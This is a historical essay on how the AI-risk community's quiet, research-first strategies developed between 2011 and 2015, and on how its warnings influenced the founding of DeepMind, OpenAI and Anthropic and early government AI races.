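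## How the fears shaped quiet, research-first strategies

Between August 2011 and April 2013, while its researchers were helping to model a race to AGI, the Singularity Institute sold its public conference, changed its name, cut back its public outreach and turned to mathematical research. The reasons it published at each step were mostly about money, talent and academic credibility, though the changes would also fit a fear of public alarm. The fears had more influence on smaller choices, such as how to describe the problem to AI researchers.

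### The plan of 2011

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) called for publicity as well as research. Its staff wanted to solve research problems in Friendly AI, attract people and money, and run the organisation better. They planned to look for researchers at universities and mathematics contests, and to expand the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people and coverage from *Time*, NPR and the *New York Times*. Under "targeted interactions with the public", the plan listed the radio programme *All Things Considered*, the technology site Gizmodo and documentary crews.

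The message was reassuring, however. The institute's stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence benefited society, and its president, Michael Vassar, wrote that machines with stable, beneficial goals could bring "unprecedented well-being". The plan compared safety work to the extra strength engineers build into a bridge. It contained no requests to Congress and did not mention a backlash or a race. This fits Yudkowsky's advice in 2000 to manage alarm through wording, but any charity looking for donors might have written the same thing.

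The staff also hoped that publishing more research would make the institute more credible, which would help it raise funds and work with the best researchers. This shows that they cared about its scientific standing, but saw it as something to gain rather than something that publicity might destroy.

The institute planned to hand its training in clear reasoning to another organisation so it could concentrate on Friendly AI. In the LessWrong discussion of the *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, a reader asked why it didn't hand over the Summit too. The fairly obvious reason, given in the plan, was that the Summit had begun to make a profit.

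### Open questions in 2012

In March 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who had taken over from Vassar in 2011, started a series of LessWrong posts. His *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) listed questions he wanted to answer, including how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, how safety researchers should deal with governments and companies, and which open problems were dangerous to discuss. People at a workshop after the 2011 Summit had contributed others, including whether there was any such thing as bad publicity for AI risk.

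These lists are good evidence that people around the institute were thinking about the feared reactions, but those people had not settled on silence. Muehlhauser counted raising awareness among the possible strategies, alongside differential technological development, Bostrom's later name for what Yudkowsky had called selective support. The posts that followed covered the history of the subject and a probability tree, and did not settle the question about publicity. In November 2012 Muehlhauser included political action in a list of ways to reduce the risk.

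### The sale of the Summit and the turn to mathematics

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012), a Californian organisation that taught courses on new technologies, announced that it had bought the Summit. The sale also led the institute to change its name. It agreed to give up the word "Singularity" because the two organisations were easy to confuse, and it became MIRI after some market research. Nothing suggests that anyone chose the new name to calm the public, although in 1999 Yudkowsky had imagined a press release that never mentioned the Singularity.

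Muehlhauser told supporters in the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that the institute had spent 12 years mostly building a movement. That work had produced enough supporters and potential researchers, so he declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team".

The new strategy followed in April, after months of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI, 2013) gave two reasons for doing less public outreach. It was not clear that more outreach would achieve much, and two university groups, FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, were now doing it with a prestige that MIRI could not match.

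The second reason counts against the idea that MIRI was afraid of attention. MIRI was content to let others address the public, and pointed to the press coverage of the Cambridge centre in November 2012 as an example of what prestige could do. That coverage was fairly sensational. MIRI's own newsletter had linked to an article headlined "Killer robots? Cambridge brains to assess AI risk".

MIRI chose mathematics for several reasons. Good strategic research was hard to buy because very few people knew enough to do it, whereas a small mathematics workshop cost about $5,000. Yudkowsky had also done more technical work on Friendly AI than anyone else. Academics often ignored strategic research because it was speculative and rested on assumptions they did not share.

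Mathematics was easier to spread because a logician could find a problem interesting without believing that AI is dangerous. One problem MIRI wanted to solve involved an AI that will replace itself with an improved version only if it can prove that the new version's conclusions will be true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. The AI therefore can't straightforwardly approve a successor that reasons by the same rules, let alone a more powerful one. When MIRI posted a draft of an early result, Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers commented within hours.

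This was a very pure form of the quiet approach, because recruiters did not have to alarm anyone. It would also have solved the problem of lost standing. But MIRI presented the choice as a way to get more research done, and it had wanted to do so long before 2013. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that the transition had been a goal "for roughly a decade".

In October 2013 three outsiders questioned MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and now the chief executive of Anthropic. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (MIRI, 2014), the published transcript, begins with Karnofsky asking what Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were working on and why.

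Yudkowsky answered that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so MIRI had to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of giving a dangerous AGI project, 30 years later, some results that would make its AI safe. A project would need to have worried about safety from the start, and far more than any did in 2013. Muehlhauser thought that technical work attracted more capable people and would teach MIRI things about strategy that nobody could learn by theorising alone. He added that other groups had taken over much of the strategic research and community-building. Neither man mentioned a backlash or a race in these opening answers, although they were talking to people who knew the subject well.

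The participants also disagreed about how the world would respond to a warning. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Karnofsky and Amodei thought it relatively easy to get people to rally usefully behind safety issues, and Yudkowsky thought it hard. Three months later, in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), Yudkowsky gave the example of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, saying that if something similar happened again, Barack Obama would not read the letter. Karnofsky disagreed.

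Yudkowsky seems by then to have expected indifference more than overreaction, since someone who expects the president to ignore a letter can't be very worried that it will start another Manhattan Project. Expecting indifference differs from the arguments about harm, because a warning nobody listens to does neither good nor damage. It is a reason to spend one's money on something else, but not a reason to stop other people from speaking, as a serious fear of a race would be.

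### Could the world's elites cope?

In May 2013 Muehlhauser asked LessWrong readers whether politicians, officials and other powerful people would handle the creation of AI well without special efforts by people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. He listed the Iraq War and the 2008 financial crisis among the reasons for doubt, and the successful effort to track dangerous asteroids among the reasons for hope.

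Whether elites will handle AI risk well matters to the choice between warning and silence, but either answer could discourage a campaign. A campaign is unnecessary if elites will notice the danger in time, and if they are likely to blunder, it hands them a problem they will mishandle. Campaigning makes most sense if elites are competent but inattentive.

One optimistic reader expected concern about AI to reach political leaders by itself, spreading first through the scientific community and then to the policy advisers who listen to scientists. If he was right, anyone who persuaded scientists was already doing what was needed to reach governments. He considered the arguments no harder to understand than those for climate change, and blamed the failures of climate policy on bad incentives. He also thought it might be enough for a tenth of AI researchers, or fewer, to work on safety.

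Other readers found this complacent. One pointed out that most mathematicians and computer scientists did not care about AI risk, so politicians were unlikely to start, and that calling AI a global catastrophe would not worry someone who thought he could just unplug it. The same critic argued that wider knowledge of the dangers could help or harm, since exciting results and the wrong kind of press might encourage more unsafe research. Another said that scientists might now avoid seriously studying the risks of their own work for fear of losing funding. Both worries are fears about public alarm, but they came from readers, and MIRI had announced its new strategy the month before.

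### The academic route in Oxford

FHI had always depended on academic respectability, and it kept studying strategy after MIRI turned to mathematics. It also increased its public outreach as MIRI reduced its own. The circle as a whole therefore continued its public work in 2013 but shifted it towards people with better credentials.

Those people tended to write soberly. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), published in the journal of the Royal Institute of Philosophy, quoted Alan Turing's expectation that machines would eventually take control and observed that they "may not share our values". Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published by Oxford University Press the same year, was much longer and more frightening, but it was still a scholarly book, and he did not ask readers to demand a law.

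Bostrom did write at length about races. He repeated the advice to collaborate from *Racing to the Precipice* and proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. He wanted developers to commit to it early, while nobody knew who would win. This was a reason to discuss the race openly with developers long before it started.

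He was much less hopeful about stopping. Near the end of the book he compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. A sensible child would put it down and fetch an adult, but there are many children, each with a trigger, and one of them is bound to press it. Someone who believes this has little reason to campaign for a moratorium, regardless of his views on public alarm.

Bostrom also favoured choosing the first supporters carefully. He wanted early donors to be astute and altruistic, because they could shape the field's culture before people with selfish interests moved in. He thought it could be worth giving up some technical progress to fill the field with people who cared about safety and truth. A mass campaign would have made this selection impossible. This is probably the best argument for the quiet approach that doesn't depend on a backlash, although it assumes that whoever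 does the selecting can tell who is altruistic.

Bostrom could choose the publisher and tone of *Superintelligence*, but he could not control who read it. The book reached a mass audience, and Musk, its most famous reader, recommended it in an August 2014 message about AI and nuclear weapons.

### Who heard what

The institute's records show roughly how the quiet approach worked, though it was never a single written policy. Staff looked for people who could contribute, mainly mathematicians, AI developers, philosophers and donors. Some donors then did the same. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Tallinn described talking to AI developers and finding that they were not necessarily aware of the problem.

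The wording depended on the listener, and a mathematician could hear only about Löb's theorem. According to MIRI's (2014) published notes on a January 2014 conversation, Steinhardt said he would talk to other computer scientists about badly engineered systems, point out that people were relying more and more on autonomous ones, and ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar text called "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but some people were not excited by it.

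Such wording was honest, because AGI that destroyed the world would be an unacceptable software error. But an engineer who joined the field to stop software errors could reasonably spend his career on self-driving cars and never think about AGI. Those who described the danger mildly to avoid putting researchers off also gave them less reason to treat it as urgent.

Quiet outreach took place through workshops, university visits, papers and private conversations. MIRI sent introductory papers to dozens of contacts a month after they had shown an interest. In MIRI's *2013 in Review: Strategic and Expository Research* (2014), Muehlhauser classed outreach to researchers as a research activity, so MIRI's 2013 cuts to outreach applied only to outreach aimed at non-researchers.

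The institute's secrets were mainly technical. Yudkowsky and a few colleagues worked on the mathematics of AGI between 2005 and 2007 and published almost none of it, partly because they did not want to speed up AGI before they had made matching progress on safety. MIRI also removed private material from the transcripts of its strategy conversations, but it never hid its belief that AI could end human life. The December 2012 newsletter, which government officials could have read, explained how a machine might displace humanity as a side effect of taking the oxygen, carbon and space that people need.

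### Puerto Rico

The best example of the quiet approach was a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and three others had founded the institute the year before to reduce the risks of powerful technologies. The conference brought together people who seldom met, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind, as well as university researchers such as Stuart Russell and Bart Selman, economists and lawyers. Even Hibbard attended, 12 years after he had called for a public movement to regulate AI.

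The organisers barred journalists, and participants agreed not to reveal who had said what. Researchers could therefore admit to worrying about AGI without being named in a newspaper story illustrated with a killer robot, and company directors could discuss competition without alarming their investors.

The open letter that came out of the meeting was equally careful. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote about avoiding "potential pitfalls". They attached a long list of research topics, from proving that software meets its specification to studying how automation affects jobs. They did not ask for a ban, a moratorium or any new law. The letter was mild enough that both Yudkowsky and Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2008 and 2009, could sign it.

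Within days, Musk promised $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and on 1 July the Future of Life Institute announced that 37 of them would share about $7 million. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre at Oxford and Cambridge for research on AI strategy. This single round of grants was about 14 times the Singularity Institute's annual spending in 2011.

The Puerto Rico conference seems to have succeeded through quiet persuasion, but it also owed a lot to public warnings about AI. Hawking and Musk had spent much of 2014 giving such warnings, and Musk was the main donor. Without them, fewer researchers might have thought the trip worthwhile. The quiet meeting may have worked because it gave AI researchers a respectable way to respond to public alarm that others had already raised. Journalists still reported the letter as a warning about dangerous machines.

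Fear for the subject's scientific standing probably influenced the design of the meeting. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalled that the organisers had wanted to bring AI safety into the mainstream of research, though he was writing after the plan had succeeded. Organisers also close meetings for the more ordinary reason that people who work for rival companies speak more freely without reporters in the room.

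The organisers had no general objection to public campaigns or bans. In July 2015 the same institute published another open letter, in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The letter warned of an arms race. Its signatories also argued for a ban because they thought killer robots would turn the public against the whole field of AI, the same fear that could lead people to keep quiet about AGI.

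### Paying for a field

The Open Philanthropy Project, which had grown out of GiveWell, contributed $1.2 million to the Puerto Rico grants and in 2016 made AI risk a priority. The clearest account of its reasoning is *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk by its programme officer, Dewey (2017). He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of AI with effects as large as the Industrial Revolution's by 2036.

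Dewey came close to stating the fear that alerting governments to AI's value would make them race for it. He said that as powerful governments and companies began to notice how much influence AI might give them, there could be arms races or even pre-emptive conflict, and that racing developers would spend less on safety. Because of this risk, he wanted experts who could tell governments and companies what to do in different situations. He didn't conclude that people should keep AI from their notice, and Open Philanthropy was already talking to government groups, think tanks and firms.

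Most of its effort went into technical research instead, for practical reasons. Dewey said universities already had people with the right skills for making AI reliable, so grants could support professors, students and workshops. He did not know where to find experts on AI strategy, because no academic field trained them. Technical fields were also easier to assess, because a funder can count researchers and judge their papers but cannot run repeated experiments on the long-term future to see which grants worked.

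Open Philanthropy made its grants quietly. Dewey described having long conversations with individual professors and students, because the problems that interested Open Philanthropy were unusual and hard to explain. He had found it easier than expected to reach common ground with AI researchers. This was encouraging for anyone who relied on private persuasion, though it came after two years of heavy newspaper coverage of the subject.

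### Why not campaign as well?

Each decision of 2011 to 2013 had a sufficient reason other than fear of public alarm. Even in 2013, a shortage of money limited how many researchers the institute could hire. Staff who believed that nobody else was working on the mathematics could easily have seen a national campaign as a poor use of limited resources.

People who believed that nobody could halt AI also had no reason to campaign for a halt, the most obvious thing to demand. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that AI couldn't be halted, and Bostrom made the same point in 2014 when he compared humanity to children playing with a bomb. This belief partly overlaps with the fear of a race, since both assume that some rival will always go ahead. But a person can think a ban is impossible without thinking that asking for one would do harm.

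Yudkowsky's expectations about how AI would arrive made campaigning look even less promising. In the October 2013 conversation, he said he would be much more optimistic about civilisation if AI caused a series of gradually worsening disasters that people could plot on a chart, but he didn't expect that to happen. Campaigns against other technologies have usually grown after visible accidents, and on his view a campaign about AI would have had to succeed without them.

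Hope for the technology also mattered. Most of the circle's members wanted AGI to exist eventually, provided it was safe, and the plan of 2011 promised great benefits. People who felt this way would naturally have preferred working on making AGI safe to marching against it. Some also enjoyed mathematics more than politics. Such motives seldom appear in strategy documents, so it is hard to judge how much they mattered.

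The evidence that fear of a backlash or a race kept the whole circle from campaigning comes mainly from later accounts, such as the list of reasons against slowing AI that Katja Grace published in 2022. Those accounts may well be right about conversations that nobody recorded, and Yudkowsky's writings from 2000 and 2001 show that he held some of these fears early on. But if the institute's staff had lost these fears in 2012, they would probably still have sold the Summit and hired mathematicians. They might have been more willing to spend a little time on politics, for instance by answering Muehlhauser's question about how to deal with governments.

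## Warnings and the founding of AGI companies

In the 2000s, people who worried about a race to AGI mostly imagined governments competing in it, but private companies entered first. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all set out to build AGI, and each had founders or early investors who knew the argument that AGI might kill everyone. If talk of risk drew anyone into the race, these companies are the most likely examples.

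However, the companies' founders might have gone ahead even if they had heard no warning. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, made striking progress in 2012, and Google was soon investing heavily in it, so ambitious people had ordinary reasons to enter the field. How the founders heard the warning also matters, because the quiet approach reached some people who were rich enough to start an AI company.

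### DeepMind

Peter Thiel had funded the Singularity Institute since the winter of 2005. At the 2009 Singularity Summit he appeared on a panel with Yudkowsky. The New Atlantis reported that he said it was natural, once he had learned about the Singularity, to get on board and "save the world". Few other investors would have listened to a plan to build AGI.

Demis Hassabis, a former game designer with a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, was starting such a company, DeepMind, in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to LittleSis, a website that tracks connections among powerful people, he met Thiel and secured his backing at the Summit. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting, Business Insider reports, citing the *New York Times*. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight,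 two pieces of equal value. Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

Hagey (2025) writes in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky, besides helping to provide the venue, strongly influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. But Yudkowsky had begun by wanting to speed up the Singularity, and many people came to the Summit because they were excited about AGI, so warnings don't account for all the influence Hagey describes.

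At least one founder took the danger seriously. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. But he and Hassabis did not need warnings about AI to make them want to build AGI. Legg has credited one of Kurzweil's optimistic books with convincing him that AGI was coming. Hassabis had been putting AI into games since the 1990s, and Fast Company Middle East describes the founders' aim as developing algorithms that could at least match human cognitive ability.

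The circle's main contribution to DeepMind was probably an introduction to an investor. DeepMind found its first backer in 2010, when AGI was still a disreputable subject, so the advances of 2012 can't explain how it got started. Hassabis spent a year preparing, which suggests that he did not expect many other chances. Another rich enthusiast might have funded the company eventually, but perhaps not until deep learning made the idea look less foolish.

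Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the Singularity Institute, invested in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and acquired about 1 per cent of the company. An investor who feared AGI could hope to influence the people building it, but his money also funded their work. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. The purchase gave DeepMind far more computing power, and it also gave other people a reason to fear Google.

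### Altman's email and the launch of OpenAI

Elon Musk was one of those people. He told a jury in April 2026 that the idea for OpenAI came partly from a quarrel with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, who had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans than about AI. Gold, Delouya and Maruf (2026) report in *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* that Musk thought Page was not concerned enough about safety and wanted an open-source non-profit as a counterpoint to Google. According to SecurityWeek, Musk said Google had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" at the time.

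Musk was suing OpenAI when he said this, but correspondence from 2015 supports much of his account. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles messages released through the lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, begins with an email from Sam Altman to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

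Sam Altman suggested to Elon Musk that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, its researchers would earn as much as people at a successful start-up, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

Altman's reasoning is close to that of the imaginary defence official who wanted America to go first. It requires believing that AGI is dangerous, that somebody will build it, and that one's own team would build it more safely than the rival. The first two beliefs were common in the AI-risk circle, and people who adopted them there had only to trust themselves more than their rivals to conclude that they should start a company.

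Yudkowsky did not draw that conclusion, because he thought nobody yet knew how to make an AGI safe. If so, it makes little difference who builds one first. Altman and Musk seem to have thought it mattered a great deal. They worried about an accident, but also about one company controlling a very powerful technology. A second company can help prevent that kind of control even if it does nothing to prevent an accident.

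In June Altman sent Musk a fuller plan. The laboratory would create the first general AI, treat safety as a "first-class requirement" and start with seven to ten people. Five governors would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires as governors.

The two men had also discussed a public letter about regulation. Altman advised waiting until the laboratory was under way, when he could present the letter as his thoughts on the limits that safety required. He expected more people to support it then. Musk agreed to everything. They had put off the plan's only public campaigning to start building first. The announcement that launched OpenAI in December did not call for any law.

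The founders took care not to frighten anyone with the announcement. In November Musk suggested the name "Freemind", as the opposite of what he saw as DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". According to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), he was open to a name connected with Alan Turing as long as it didn't sound too ominous, but wanted to avoid alluding to the Turing test because it would suggest they were replacing humans. In private he was much blunter, writing that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to humanity's existence, "action should follow belief".

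The draft announcement promised to benefit humanity and spread the technology widely. Musk said its whole purpose was to attract talented researchers. He also wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment instead of $100 million, so that the project would not look hopeless beside Google and Facebook. He eventually gave about $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

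Competition with DeepMind began before the public had heard of OpenAI. On the morning of the launch, 11 December, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. He wanted to give the staff a strong sense of urgency. In the terms of the 2013 race model, OpenAI added a team to the race and considerably increased the enmity between teams.

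In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted wrote to Musk that OpenAI's plan to give AI away would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied to his colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but he didn't discuss whether there should be another laboratory.

The suspicion that had led OpenAI's founders to start the lab soon divided them. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". They said it was therefore a bad idea to give Musk enough control to become a dictator himself. Musk left the board in February 2018.

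### What the lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. The May 2015 email was already public when the trial opened in April 2026. The trial added exhibits such as the "Freemind" exchange and an October 2015 message in which Altman proposed a Safety Board as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. Several founders also testified under oath.

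Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that Musk had grown more worried as AI advanced, particularly because he thought the government was doing too little about the risks, and that this worry had led him to develop OpenAI. Molo said there would be no OpenAI without Musk (KIOS, *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster*, 2026). Altman had once told Musk much the same in a private message that also complained about Musk's public attacks. Musk apologised in his reply but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake" (Fortune, 2026).

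OpenAI's lawyers said Musk had wanted total control and had sued when a rival succeeded without him. One of them said he had turned up every few weeks to give advice and had sometimes yelled at people for not moving fast enough. Someone who sincerely feared AI could have acted this way if his greatest fear was that DeepMind would win.

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding who was right about the founders' motives. The judge had told the lawyers that the safety of AI was not on trial. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the time limits for suing as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the case. An antitrust question remained open, according to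 SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026), and Musk announced an appeal.

The 2015 emails are therefore better evidence than anything the court decided. The founders wrote them in private, years before the lawsuit. But Altman was asking Musk for money and knew that Musk was afraid of Google, so he had a reason to write about Google whatever he believed. His co-founders Brockman and Sutskever also had doubts, and in 2017 they asked Altman whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

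### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's strategy with Karnofsky in 2013, later led a team working on AI safety at OpenAI. During that period, according to Mint's *The messy courtroom drama over AI's biggest breakup*, he helped award a trophy of a golden donkey's backside to an intern whom Musk had called a "jackass" for challenging him about safety at a company meeting. The trophy later turned up at the trial. In 2021 Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic.

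In a March 2023 statement, Anthropic explained why it was building frontier models, the most capable AI models. It expected AI to have a very large impact, perhaps within a decade, and thought nobody yet knew how to make powerful systems reliably safe. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. To study these dangers and methods, researchers needed such models, which are expensive to build. Anthropic also hoped that a safety-minded company at the frontier could influence governments and the rest of the industry.

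Anthropic acknowledged that it might speed up the race. It said it had finished a first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. About a year later, it released Claude. A company that needs enormous sums for computing has to show investors and customers what it can do, so it can't keep its best models to itself for long.

The argument about research is stronger than any in Altman's first email, because it would be a reason to build AGI-like systems even if nobody else were reckless. But it does not show that safety researchers need their own company, since they could study other developers' models if given enough access. Anthropic's founders had that kind of access at OpenAI and still chose to leave.

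OpenAI had begun as the careful alternative to Google, on the argument that a safer team should go first. After leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders applied the same argument to it. Musk then started xAI, which OpenAI (2024) dates to March 2023 in its own history of its dispute with him. Each new company became another rival for the others to worry about. The podcast episode *Speedrun* describes Musk, Altman and Amodei as people who warned about superintelligence and then raced to build it because each believed that he alone could do it safely. This oversimplifies their motives, since they also wanted the benefits of AI and had disagreed about control of OpenAI.

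By 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, the first AGI company, was warning that the leading laboratories might be in a "race to the bottom", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). At Musk's trial, Stuart Russell testified that there was concern at Google DeepMind about being in a race it couldn't pull out of, PC Gamer reported.

### Would the companies have arisen anyway?

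Companies would almost certainly have competed over deep learning on a large scale even without the AI-risk circle. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk that five years of progress had shown that neural networks, one of the oldest ideas in AI, were right all along and had only needed modern hardware. He estimated that Google Brain, a research team separate from DeepMind, had about 100,000 graphics chips and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. Google and Facebook wanted the technology for their existing products, so they had reason to pursue it without hearing any warnings about extinction.

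Without talk of AI risk, OpenAI would have been less likely to exist in 2015, because it would have lacked both a mission to offer researchers and the money it depended on from Elon Musk, who was afraid of DeepMind. As a non-profit with no product, it needed the mission because the researchers it wanted could earn far more elsewhere. One had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, roughly seven times the $175,000 salary OpenAI was offering, though OpenAI added some stock.

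Google's interest in AGI also depended partly on the circle. Much of it came with DeepMind, whose co-founder Hassabis had met its first large investor at the Singularity Institute's conference. Without the circle, DeepMind as well as OpenAI might have turned out differently, and Musk might never have had a frightening rival to respond to.

Anthropic's founders in turn came from OpenAI. By 2021, though, companies that made no special claim about extinction had also begun working on language models. One was Cohere, which former Google researchers had helped found in 2019. Investors would probably have funded more competitors regardless of anyone's views on risk.

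The circle probably influenced who led the race, and perhaps when it became intense, more than whether there would be one. Some of its members regard that as a success, because they would rather AGI come from companies whose founders have thought about the danger than from a trading firm or a social network that has not. Whether they are right depends on two things that no one has estimated well: how much more careful these companies are than the ones that would have taken their place, and how many years of preparation the world lost.

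### Altman's and Yudkowsky's verdicts

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) reprinted the message.

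He was partly teasing a critic who had accused companies like his of endangering everyone, and he had an interest in sharing the responsibility. But few people knew better why OpenAI began, and Hagey's account of DeepMind supports the second claim. "More than anyone else" is an exaggeration, because it would place Yudkowsky ahead of the researchers who made deep learning work and the companies that paid for the chips.

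In 2021, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that nothing else Musk had done could make up for the damage OpenAI's launch had done to humanity's chances of survival. He thought people had been starting to cooperate, and that Musk had wrecked this by shifting the question to who would own AGI.

The founding of OpenAI may have weakened cooperation between Musk and DeepMind's founders. In January 2015 they met in Puerto Rico and supported the same open letter on safety research, and 11 months later they were bidding for the same researchers. However, Google already owned DeepMind by then, and nobody had promised to slow down or to share control of what they built. The cooperation might not have survived the first valuable product even without OpenAI.

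### A warning delivered in private

Public alarm played little part in the founding of these companies. Hassabis approached Thiel in person at a conference for people already interested in the Singularity. Musk quarrelled with Page in private and spent weeks discussing with Altman their fears of AI falling into the wrong hands, according to Fortune (2026). In March 2015, two months before his email to Musk, Altman published a blog post in favour of regulating superhuman AI and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for reading drafts. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021.

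Public and private warnings cannot be fully separated. Anyone could buy a ticket to the Summit or a copy of *Superintelligence*, which both Musk and Altman recommended. Musk had also warned the public himself in 2014, but he was already worried by then, so those warnings do not explain how he became worried. There was no mass campaign that could have prompted his concern, and frightened voters were not demanding an alternative to Google.

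The quiet approach therefore carried a risk similar to the one its supporters saw in open campaigning. Unlike an ordinary voter, a frightened billionaire could hire Google's best researchers. If the circle privately convinced 20 people rich enough to start an AI company, and each had a 5 per cent chance of starting one in response, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰).

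Private persuasion also led to funding for much of the early research on safety, including the grants that followed the Puerto Rico conference, so the founding of these companies does not prove that silence would have been better. A public campaign would also have reached Musk and Altman, but it might have given them another way to respond, since Molo said that the government's inaction was one of Musk's reasons for starting OpenAI. A campaign seems less likely to have changed Altman's plans. He already favoured regulation in 2015, but he thought it almost impossible to stop AI and wanted his laboratory running before he asked for any rules.

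## Whether warnings drew governments into a race

Governments took longer than companies to compete over AI. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI, and by 2025 the United States had an official plan for winning the race. People in the AI-risk community had feared that warnings about AGI would cause governments to compete. Officials could also have been responding to an impressive AI system, companies that wanted contracts and lighter regulation, or ordinary military rivalry. If warnings were the cause, we would expect officials to have talked about AGI or taken advice from people who did, and to have acted only after hearing the warnings.

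### China's plan and the American response

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. Professors who advised the Chinese government told the *New York Times* that the match against Lee had been a kind of Sputnik moment. AlphaGo probably encouraged the plan, given the professors' account and the timing, but these don't show that it was the main cause. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that the planners also wanted a "safer, more comfortable and convenient society", a goal that sounds like industrial policy. Nothing suggests that warnings of extinction influenced them.

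The AI-risk circle may have contributed to the plan by accident. DeepMind met its first big investor at the Singularity Institute's conference, and without that meeting there might have been no AlphaGo to impress Chinese officials. But those officials were reacting to a working system rather than a warning. Similarly, British evidence that an atomic bomb was feasible probably did more than Einstein's letter to advance the American bomb program.

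American fears of losing an AI race to China began with the 2017 plan, according to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online AI policy publication Transformer. Companies quickly used these fears in arguments that did not depend on AGI. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, sponsored an article with a Washington think tank that compared the contest to the space race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors.

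In 2017, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up, according to Transformer, which cites the *New Yorker*. His warning closely resembled Szilárd's approach to Roosevelt, since a man who believed AGI could be dangerous privately told his government that a rival was building it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". At least in this case, officials were harder to alarm than the circle had feared.

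### The security commission and the chip controls

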